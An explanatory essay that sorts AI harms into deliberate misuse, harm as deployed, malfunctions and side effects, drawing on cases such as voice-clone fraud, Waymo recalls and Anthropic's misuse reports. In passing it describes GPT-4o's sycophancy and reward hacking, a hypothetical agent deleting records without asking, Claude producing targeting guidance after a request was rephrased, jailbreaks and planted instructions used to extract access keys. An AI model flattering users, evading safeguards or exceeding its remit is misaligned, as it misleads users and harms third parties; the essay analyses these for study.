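# Classifying AI harms by intent: misuse, malfunction and unintended consequences

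## Two questions that separate the kinds of AI harm

Classifying AI harms by intent means asking, for each case in which an AI system contributed to harm, whether anyone meant the harm to happen. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people often treat an AI risk as either an accident or an act of misuse. These two categories are too few, because "accident" covers both systems that malfunctioned and systems that worked exactly as their makers wanted but still hurt people, and these need quite different repairs.

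*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a now familiar type of fraud, in which criminals copy a relative's voice to frighten a family. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads road signals and causes a collision.

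The next case is a social media feed that its developer trained to keep people scrolling. They do, and some of them end up worse off. Evidence of such harm comes from a related product, the AI companion, an app that simulates a personal relationship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, cites multiple studies in which products built for engagement fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged users to take dangerous actions. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. In the last case, an agency orders surveillance software that recognises faces and follows people without their consent, and the software works as ordered.

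### The two questions

Two questions mostly sort these cases: did a person mean the harm, and did the system meet its specification? Someone wanted the family deceived and someone wanted those people followed, but nobody wanted the collision or the loneliness. Only the car did something its builders had designed it not to do. The voice clone was good, the feed held people's attention, and the cameras found the right faces.

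A specification is what the developer designed the system to do. It may be written down or exist only as a training objective, the measure of success that the system is trained to improve. The answers to the two questions give four possible combinations.

| | The system met its specification | The system failed its specification |
|---|---|---|
| **A person meant the harm** | Deliberate misuse (the cloned voice) or harm as deployed (the surveillance system) | Mixed incident (none of the four cases) |
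| **Nobody meant the harm** | Side effect (the feed) | Malfunction (the car) |

Misuse and harm as deployed share the upper left cell, but they differ in what the system was for. Misuse means using a system against its intended purpose, and it is deliberate when the person means the harm or the wrong. Harm as deployed follows from a system doing what the organisation running it wanted. Perset and colleagues give the example of someone using a face recognition system developed for security to surveil people without their consent, which they classify as intentional misuse. If the vendor had sold the same software for covert tracking, the injury would not change, but the case would count as harm as deployed.

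Chin arrives at a similar pair of questions by treating intent and "competency" as separate dimensions of a risk. Under competency, models either succeed at something people do not want or fail at something people do want. This is close to asking whether a system met its specification, but the standard is what people want. Suppose a developer designs a translation tool to get nine sentences in ten right, and it mistranslates the dosage on a medicine label. The tool has failed at what its users want while meeting its specification. An investigator can often look up a specification, which is an advantage of judging a system against it, but a low standard is easy to meet.

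### Who is involved, and what the system is for

An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Perset and colleagues' longer definition includes indirect causes and lists the harms that qualify: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a hazard. The definition of an incident does not depend on intent, so the fraud and the collision are both incidents.

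In the question about intent, "a person" can mean the developer, the deployer, the user or a third party. The developer builds the system and supplies it under its own name; European Union law calls this party the provider. The deployer is the organisation or professional under whose authority the system runs. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer, so someone trying out an app at home is not one. The user is whoever operates the system, such as a member of the deployer's staff or a private customer. A third party is anyone else who acts on or through the system, such as an attacker who plants instructions on a web page for an AI assistant to read.

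These parties often want different things. In the surveillance case, the agency means to follow people, while the developer may have meant only to sell software. Calling a harm "intended" can therefore be unclear unless the speaker specifies whose intention they mean.

The developer defines the intended purpose. Under the EU AI Act, it is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose differs from the specification. For example, a voice-cloning service could forbid impersonation in its terms but have no check against it in its software. A fraudster who used the service to clone a stranger's voice would violate the intended purpose even though the software performed to specification.

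### Where the table strains

Attacks that exploit a flaw fall in the upper right cell, where the harm requires both bad intent and a faulty system. Jailbreaking is the standard example. A user writes prompts that get around a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. The user means harm, and the system fails to refuse requests it was designed to refuse. If another developer never built any safeguards, the same user could get the same content from a system that met its specification, and the case would be plain misuse. A developer could thus avoid having harms counted as failures by promising less, which is a good reason not to treat meeting the specification as proof that the developer is blameless.

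Some deployers want the act without wanting the harm. A rough test is whether the deployer could still achieve its aim if the harm were removed. The company behind the feed would presumably be happy to have the attention without the loneliness, so the loneliness is a side effect. The surveillance agency could not achieve its aim without the harm, because following people without their consent is both. A harder case is a warehouse owner who uses AI to set the pace of work, knowing that some workers will injure themselves keeping up. The owner wants speed and would gladly do without the injuries, so the test classes them as a side effect. But many people would say that an owner who knew about the injuries and carried on is closer to the agency than to the company behind the feed. The table has one row for intended harm and one for unintended harm, and neither fits well when the deployer expects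 the harm but doesn't want it.

The table has no separate category for carelessness either. Perset and colleagues describe an operator who misinterprets an AI system's recommendations and acts wrongly, though the system may have functioned as intended. Nobody meant harm and the specification was not at fault, so this case falls under side effects in the table, although that term describes human error poorly.

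Both questions are harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools over many steps with little human direction. Suppose an agent instructed to free up storage deletes a colleague's only copy of some records. No person intended the loss. Whether the agent met its specification depends on what counts as the specification, because it achieved the objective but its developer's written rules may well have required it to ask first. The question about intent applies only to people, so the table does not cover whether an agent could itself intend a harm.

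Part of the difficulty is that "malfunction" also has a wider sense. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. They also describe "goal misspecification", in which the objective a developer sets is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted, and they call this a failure mode. In this sense the feed might count as a malfunction, if its developer wanted satisfied users but measured scrolling instead. The narrower sense seems more useful for sorting incidents, because it separates a system with a bug to fix from one like the feed, which is working but needs a different objective.

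### How two well-known schemes divide the same ground

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only large-scale disasters and sorts them by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause. An "AI race", in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, has an environmental or structural cause. "Organizational risks" are accidental, and "rogue AIs", systems that escape their makers' control, have an internal cause. Neither scheme was built on the two questions, so the matches below are approximate.

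| Kind of harm | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use (intentional) |
| Harm as deployed | Malicious use, if the deployer means harm | Malicious use (intentional), for surveillance and censorship |
| Mixed incident | Malicious use and malfunctions together | Malicious use (intentional) or organizational risks (accidental) |
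| Side effect | No single category | Rogue AIs (internal), if the objective was flawed |
| Malfunction | Malfunctions | Organizational risks (accidental) or rogue AIs (internal) |
| Harm from competition or mass adoption | Systemic risks | AI race (environmental or structural) |

Side effects are the kind of harm that fits least well into Bengio and colleagues' categories. They discuss engagement-driven products under manipulation, which they class as malicious use, even though they describe the effects as unintended. They return to AI companions under risks to human autonomy, which they class as systemic. They acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

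Hendrycks and colleagues have similar trouble with mixed incidents. They list the theft of an AI system by malicious actors as an organizational risk, alongside accidental leaks, even though theft is deliberate. The placement makes sense from the point of view of the laboratory whose security failed, and it shows that one event can be an attack to one party and an accident to another.

The bottom row does not fit any cell in the two-by-two table. It includes what writers on AI call structural risk, which comes from incentives and competition rather than from any one actor's malice or error. The two questions classify single incidents, so they don't work well for gradual changes such as a labour market shifting over ten years.

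### What the classification is for

The most practical use of this classification is choosing a remedy. Chin lists separate measures for each type of intent. Those against intentional harm include checking who the customers are, detecting and disrupting malicious use, and strengthening security around models. The shorter list for unintentional harm consists of better accountability and analysis of why incidents happened. Identity checks on customers would not have helped in the case of the car, just as better recognition of road signals would not protect a family from a fraudster on the phone. A side effect calls for changing the system's objective. Harm as deployed may have no engineering remedy, because the system already does what its owner wants, so the remaining option is to restrain the owner.

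Classification also bears on responsibility. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as regulation spreads, the definition of an incident helps determine the obligations and liabilities of everyone from developer to deployer. The kind of harm suggests where to look first: at the user for deliberate misuse, at the developer for a malfunction, and at the deployer for harm as deployed. This is only a starting point, since responsibility for misuse may extend beyond the user. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose making developers legally liable for damage their systems cause as a remedy for malicious use.

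Measuring whether misuse is growing faster than malfunction also requires categories that different people apply in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the design of a classification determines how far records from different systems, countries and years can be added together. Several schemes can coexist, among them the MIT causal taxonomy, which sorts by entity, intent and timing. But the records are uneven. Bengio and colleagues warn that embarrassment keeps people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud, so a tally may understate this kind of misuse even with careful labeling.

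It is also unclear what to count as a single case. US prosecutors accuse three people of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The Free Press Journal's *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers* puts the number of companies defrauded in the thousands. If the allegations hold, a database could record this as one case of deliberate misuse or as several thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this choice among the field's open problems.

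## Deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse requires a person, a harmful or wrongful aim, and a use outside the system's intended purpose. If the allegations are true, the case of the three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives is easy to classify. They wanted other people's money, and they used AI for a purpose its developers presumably didn't intend.

### Removing each condition

A harm counts as misuse only if a person is behind it; otherwise it is a malfunction or a side effect. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, leave out cases in which a system invents facts or gives biased answers with no discernible actor behind the harm. The person does not have to be operating the system at the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) an espionage group whose thirteen AI agents collected material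 from websites on a schedule. This is still misuse, because people had set the agents to work.

The person who intends the harm does not have to be the user. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. If such a researcher asked a chatbot for help today, meaning no harm, the case would still be deliberate misuse by the programme's directors, who would intend harm even though they never used the chatbot themselves.

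Without a harmful or wrongful aim, an act is carelessness or an honest experiment. The definition includes "wrongful" because some misuse isn't meant to injure anyone. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives students cheating on their homework as an example of what it calls nonmalicious misuse. These students break a rule to get a grade. The drawback of including wrongs is that people disagree about what is wrong more often than about what is harmful.

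Misuse can be deliberate even if it fails to achieve its aim. Anthropic found a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but had very few real readers. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the test firing appears to have failed. Both cases are deliberate misuse, but neither is clearly an incident, because an incident requires harm.

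If the use falls within the system's intended purpose, the case is classified as harm as deployed. One event can be deliberate misuse of one system and harm as deployed by another. Anthropic describes an app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with Claude-powered personas, which it passed off as human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio was misusing Claude, but the apps worked as the studio intended. The same is true of a surveillance platform that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service.

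*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) defines misuse as use for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", so any one of the three is enough. It lists "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI tools without their employer's approval, alongside deepfakes and disinformation. This grouping is reasonable for a company estimating its losses, since unapproved tools can also cost it money. But a total compiled this way doesn't measure malice, because it can include uses with no malicious intent.

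### What deliberate misuse is not

A breach of the developer's terms is easy to establish, but it does not by itself show deliberate misuse. Anthropic banned a researcher who had used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The programme's explicit goal was to develop new painkillers and other medicines, though the same methods could yield paralysing agents. Anthropic banned the researcher for evading its block on users in certain regions, and it says of the scientists in its biology cases that it does "not assert that they intended harm". This evidence therefore does not establish anything more than the breach. If breaking the terms were enough to count as misuse, a developer could create more misuse just by writing more rules, so misuse has to involve some other wrong.

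Careless use differs from deliberate misuse because the user doesn't intend harm. In 2023 Samsung banned ChatGPT from company devices after staff entered confidential material into it. Marchal and colleagues list the episode as an example of a "privacy compromise", which they classify as a tactic for attacking AI systems. But the staff seem to have wanted help with their work, in which case they were not attacking the system.

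Off-label users acting in good faith also have no aim to cause harm, but they knowingly depart from the intended purpose. The term comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a condition it is not approved to treat. Marchal and colleagues mention DarkBERT, which scientists made by training an openly available language model on text from the dark web. They classify it as "model diversion", which means repurposing a model in a way its developers did not envisage. The label accurately describes what happened to the model, but it also applies to a good deal of ordinary research.

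Lawful use that others condemn is the hardest to distinguish from deliberate misuse. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, to press the US Congress to act on gun violence. Marchal and colleagues include such cases in their misuse data, but acknowledge that some are neither overtly malicious nor against the tools' terms. Under the definition used here, the recordings are not deliberate misuse if listeners knew what they were hearing and the software's developer permits such uses, even if some people find them distasteful. The consultants who used AI to fabricate favourable news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website did engage in deliberate misuse, because they wanted readers to believe something false, which is a wrongful aim whether or not it broke a law.

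### Exploiting a capability or compromising the system

Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, classify misuse of generative AI by whether a tactic exploits what the system can do or compromises the system itself. A fraudster who clones a voice uses the first kind of tactic, which depends on the software working well. Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards is the second kind, because the user needs the chatbot to work badly.

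The study covers January 2023 to March 2024, so its data are now dated. The researchers gathered media reports with a tool that scans millions of online sources and a keyword search of news sites and blogs. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases. Two researchers independently read each report to identify the tactics, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They inferred people's goals from the reporting and call the result an "educated guess".

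| Goal | Times a tactic served it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping public opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| All other goals, including unclear ones | 34 | 13.7% |

The shares are out of 249 uses of a tactic, not the 191 cases, because one case can involve several tactics. Marchal and colleagues sometimes call them shares of cases, which is a little misleading.

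Nearly nine in ten of the uses exploited working capabilities, most often to imitate people. In one case, scammers impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got the worker to transfer $25 million. Only 30 uses involved compromising a system, and 28 of those were research or testing. Those 28 are not deliberate misuse, because a researcher who breaks into a system to find its weaknesses has no harmful aim. The remaining two, neither plainly malicious, were Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their images to damage any model trained on them without permission, and FreedomGPT, a chatbot offering uncensored answers.

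Attacks on AI systems may have been more common than reports suggest. Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and similar attacks may happen without publicity, and the press is more likely to notice someone impersonating a politician than a manipulated prompt. Attacks have occurred since. Anthropic describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing environment and got it to hand over the vendor's access keys.

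The distinction between a flaw and an intended capability matters because developers can try to repair a flaw, but they want to keep a capability such as producing a convincing voice. Marchal and colleagues point out that many common forms of misuse depend on capabilities, such as photorealism, that developers are working to improve. Some of the defence therefore has to come from other measures, such as teaching people to recognise these tricks before they encounter them.

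### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, a common technique that Anthropic calls illicit when companies do it covertly and without permission. Those involved include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

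In its section on cyber operations, Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, by looking at an operation's speed, scale and depth. For speed, it reports that one group of data thieves went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, it describes a lone activist who pursued 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them. These figures cover only what happened with AI. There is no control group, so the uplift is an estimate that relies on Anthropic's informed judgement of what would have happened without AI, for example that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

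Uplift also doesn't depend on intent. Anthropic judged that it had given a researcher working on bird flu mostly clerical help, partly because its safeguards had restricted the researcher to its weakest models. That estimate would be the same whether the researcher was trying to develop a vaccine or a weapon.

Cases that a developer selects are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible and of how people carry it out, but poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A separate Anthropic analysis covers a broader set of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this still includes only people the company caught. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, so anyone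 who escapes all four is missing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds, in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere.

AI developers also often cannot see the harm directly. Anthropic can watch someone plan an influence campaign and write the posts, but once the campaign goes live, it must rely on public reporting and other companies' data to follow it.

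A developer also has its own interests. In the distillation cases, Anthropic is both the investigator and the injured party, and it is accusing its competitors. Its admissions deserve more trust because it gains little from them. For example, it reports that Claude refused to help with a Chinese security report but, after the user rephrased the request, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

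### One letter, three senders

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter persuading people who gave to a children's hospital last year to give again by Friday, because a sponsor will double every gift made by then. The request might come from a charity with a real sponsor. It might also come from a careless employee at another charity, who reuses last year's notes without checking that the sponsor is still involved. The sponsor no longer is, so donors give because of a promise that is unintentionally false. Or the request might come from a fraudster who has no hospital or sponsor and adds a link to a private account.

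Apart from the link, the three letters could be identical. Only the fraudster's is deliberate misuse, because of where the money goes and what the sender knows, which is information the chatbot doesn't have. AI Snake Oil makes the same point about phishing, in which a fraudulent message lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment: "phishing emails are just regular emails!" The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, so a model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would have to refuse to write emails at all.

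There are exceptions. AI Snake Oil accepts that some material, such as sexual images of children, is objectionable whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that putting safeguards in the model itself sometimes makes sense. That seems right for outputs that are dangerous no matter who uses them, but it does not help with the letter.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's intent, but in practice it judged the wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the answer. The new training scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety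 and for helpfulness, then multiplied the two, so a clearly unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer. The method works when the information itself is dangerous, but a fundraising letter would score well on both measures even if a fraudster had requested it.

Stating the intent in the request does not solve the problem either. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Human reviewers almost always agreed that the prompts carried the intended labels, but the 20 models tested often failed to stay safe across all three versions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives no credit for unsafe answers, the best model averaged 0.56 for helpfulness. These prompts were written to reveal their intent, which a competent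 fraudster would avoid doing.

Evidence of intent is more likely to come from outside a single exchange. AI Snake Oil notes that an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has since taken place. In a case described by Anthropic, for example, a Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looked mundane. But the manager had also used Claude to write briefings for a director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

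## Malfunctions, and side effects of systems that meet their specification

When nobody intended a harm, investigators learn little from studying motives and have to study the system. To tell a malfunction from a side effect, they need to know what people wanted, what the specification required and what the system did.

### Wishes, specifications and behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, illustrates the difference with a robot that moves a mug. The designers want the mug to reach its destination on time, with nothing broken on the way. This is the ideal specification. The robot cannot learn from this goal directly, so the designers write a mathematical score, called the design specification. The score might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and take off points for slowness or for leaving the mug in the wrong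 place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does in operation.

Suppose a wheel sticks and the robot leaves the mug on the wrong desk, where it spills over someone's laptop. The score penalises a mug in the wrong place, so the robot has fallen short of its design and the damage is a malfunction. Now suppose the robot is quick, keeps its distance from everything and finds the right desk, but drips coffee along the corridor, and someone slips. The injury is a side effect, because the designers would have wanted to avoid spills but left them out of the score. A system can still be unsafe even if it meets its specification and the specification matches its designer's wishes. As Rudner and Toner note, the designer may be malicious or simply indifferent to harm.

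The distinction comes from research on machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, separated accidents that follow from a wrong objective from accidents in which the objective is right but the system learns it badly. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The terms ideal, design and revealed specification come from Ortega and Maini's post.

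*Safe Machine Learning*, the outline of an ICLR workshop, adopted DeepMind's division and listed "side effects" and "reward hacking" as separate specification problems. In reward hacking, a system exploits a discrepancy between the reward its designers wrote and the one they intended. The two belong together when classifying harms, because in both the system satisfies what its designers wrote.

Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, notes that such discrepancies also arise outside machine learning, and even outside software. In an example from Rudner and Toner, managers who want staff to understand a subject require everyone to attend a yearly training session, and staff meet that specification by sitting through sessions they mostly ignore. Machine learning makes the problem harder to avoid because designers must express what they want as a mathematical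 objective, which is usually a simplified proxy for their real aim. They also can't foresee every situation a system will encounter when millions of people use it.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, malfunctioned repeatedly on freeways in 2026. On 5 November three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from freeways because they kept entering zones where people and machines were working.

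Waymo had faced the problem before. In July it submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The report covers six entries into construction zones in Phoenix in April and seven near San Francisco in May. The cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones marking a closed lane near San Francisco. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both.

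Failing to recognise a zone is clearly a malfunction, but the second cause is harder to classify. A car that detects the cones and enters the closed lane to avoid something else might be following the priorities its engineers gave it, in which case the fault would lie in those priorities. It still seems right to call this a malfunction, because Waymo held its cars to a broader standard than those priorities and reported driving at speed through a construction zone as a defect, whatever the cause. To remedy both causes, the new software recognises zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one.

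By 29 June every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It is unclear whether the June repair was inadequate or the cars had met a new kind of closure. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and took them off freeways while it works on another remedy.

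Waymo says none of the freeway events in the November recall involved a collision or an injury, so they are strictly hazards, not incidents. Its other recall that month came after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Both faults are malfunctions, and it is partly luck that only one led to a crash.

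A car can also fail even when each of its features works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then set off again while the lights were still flashing. Waymo notes there that it had designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles. If that feature made the cars move, one intended behaviour overrode another. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which parts that appear to operate as intended interact to cause a disaster. An investigator who tested only the parts would find nothing wrong, so the car has to be judged against a specification for the whole vehicle.

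### Systems that do not work

Many malfunctions happen out of public view, in official decisions. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate the dangers of AI too often take for granted that it works. They call this the functionality assumption, and they find it among both critics and promoters of AI. The harms discussed in ethics guidelines mostly involve criminals getting hold of a working product. Much research on fairness is about how to balance accuracy against equal treatment, which presumes that the system is accurate. The assumption matters because weighing a product's benefits against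 its drawbacks makes sense only if it works. If it doesn't, there is no case for having it on the market. Whether a product works is also often easier to measure than its benefits and drawbacks. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues started from a public database of over 800 controversies about AI and algorithms. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a technology presented as AI or data-driven had caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause and merged the tags into ten kinds of failure, in four groups. The kinds and examples below are theirs. The last column sorts each example by the two questions about intent and specification, and several placements are open to dispute.

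| Group | Kind of failure | Example | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a person's appearance | Malfunction that no repair can cure |
| Impossible tasks | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from incomplete police records | Side effect, if it predicts the records well |
| Engineering | Design | Voice recognition that flagged 97% of a set of English tests | Side effect, if the aim was to miss no cheat |
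| Engineering | Implementation | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, built on corrupt data | Malfunction |
| Engineering | Missing safety features | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could switch off by accident | Malfunction with no backup |
| Post-deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with what not to do | Malfunction |
| Post-deployment | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face recognition | Mixed incident |
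| Post-deployment | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police searching for suspects with unsuitable photographs | Side effect of careless use |
| Communication | Falsified or overstated capabilities | Bookkeeping "AI" that was mostly human accountants | Deception by the seller |
| Communication | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition promoted to police with too low a threshold for a match | Depends on what the seller knew |

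People can easily mistake a faulty design for a malfunction. In 2015, for example, a testing company used voice recognition to find students who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests taken in the UK as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the British government started cancelling visas. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If the company had tuned the software to miss as few cheats as possible, the design allowed for false accusations and the software met its specification. Raji and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the company had tuned it this way.

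Raji and colleagues deliberately define failure more broadly than malfunction. They argue that checking whether a product lives up to its vendor's claims is not enough, because the vendor's specification may be too weak for the problem. The side effect category covers harms that come from a weak specification. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, reproduced the whole taxonomy under "risks from malfunctions", so anyone comparing counts of malfunctions has to check how the compilers defined the term. Raji and colleagues selected their 283 cases because the systems had failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

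The argument is also partly out of date. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of very intelligent AI extremely premature, and they thought that people worried about language models were neglecting how limited the models were. Since then, models have become capable enough to help criminals break into companies, as in the misuse cases Anthropic reported, so nobody can now dismiss a danger on the general ground that AI doesn't work. The advice to check whether a particular product works still applies, because even Waymo's cars, which are good enough to carry passengers without a driver, still enter closed lanes.

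### How a proxy does harm

A system that causes a harmful side effect may be working very well, so checking whether it works can be misleading. Suppose a company wants its feed to make people better off. It has no direct measure of that, so it trains the feed only to maximise the minutes people spend on it. The feed shows ten posts at a time. News from friends holds people for 4 minutes a post and adds 2 points to their well-being. A cooking lesson holds them for 5 minutes and adds 3 points. A quarrel among strangers holds them for 9 minutes and takes away 4 points.

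| Posts shown | Minutes | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from friends, 4 lessons, 1 quarrel | 49 | 18 |
| 9 lessons, 1 quarrel | 54 | 23 |
| 5 lessons, 5 quarrels | 70 | −5 |
| 10 quarrels | 90 | −40 |

Suppose training first replaces the friends' news with lessons. Minutes rise from 49 to 54 and well-being also rises, so a survey at this stage would have convinced the company that minutes were a good proxy for well-being. After that, the only way to gain more minutes is to replace lessons with quarrels. Each swap adds 4 minutes and lowers well-being by 7 points. The company's only measure climbs to 90, while its users end up far worse off than when they started. The system has not malfunctioned, and better engineering would only fill the feed with quarrels sooner.

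Rudner and Toner believe something similar has happened at Facebook and YouTube. Disinformation and extremist material appear to be highly engaging for some users, so systems with the seemingly innocuous objectives of increasing clicks and time on the site learn to show them that material. Crude specification errors usually come to light before launch. Rudner and Toner worry more about slow, subtle errors, which may show only after a long time or at large scale.

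An obvious fix is to measure well-being and add it to the score, but the result depends on how much weight it gets. If a point of well-being counts as much as a minute, a lesson scores 5 + 3 = 8 and a quarrel scores 9 − 4 = 5, so lessons rank higher. If a point counts for only half a minute, a lesson scores 6.5 and a quarrel 7, and the feed fills with quarrels again. With a weight of *w*, lessons rank higher only when 5 + 3*w* is greater than 9 − 4*w*, so *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. A company that measures well-being and includes it in the objective could still do the same harm by giving it too little weight.

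### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI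 believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the feed example, this can happen without anyone lowering a weight. Suppose a point of well-being counts as much as a minute, so that a lesson scores 5 + 3 = 8 and a quarrel 9 − 4 = 5. Engineers then add a count of clicks, which rises exactly in step with minutes. A lesson now scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 and a quarrel 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. Well-being has the same weight as before but is a smaller part of the total, and it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI has not published its own weights, so this example illustrates the mechanism but not the size of its effect.

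Rudner and Toner had listed learning from human feedback as one way to avoid a crude objective, since people can recognise good results they would struggle to define. But a thumbs-up is also a proxy. It records that someone liked an answer, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

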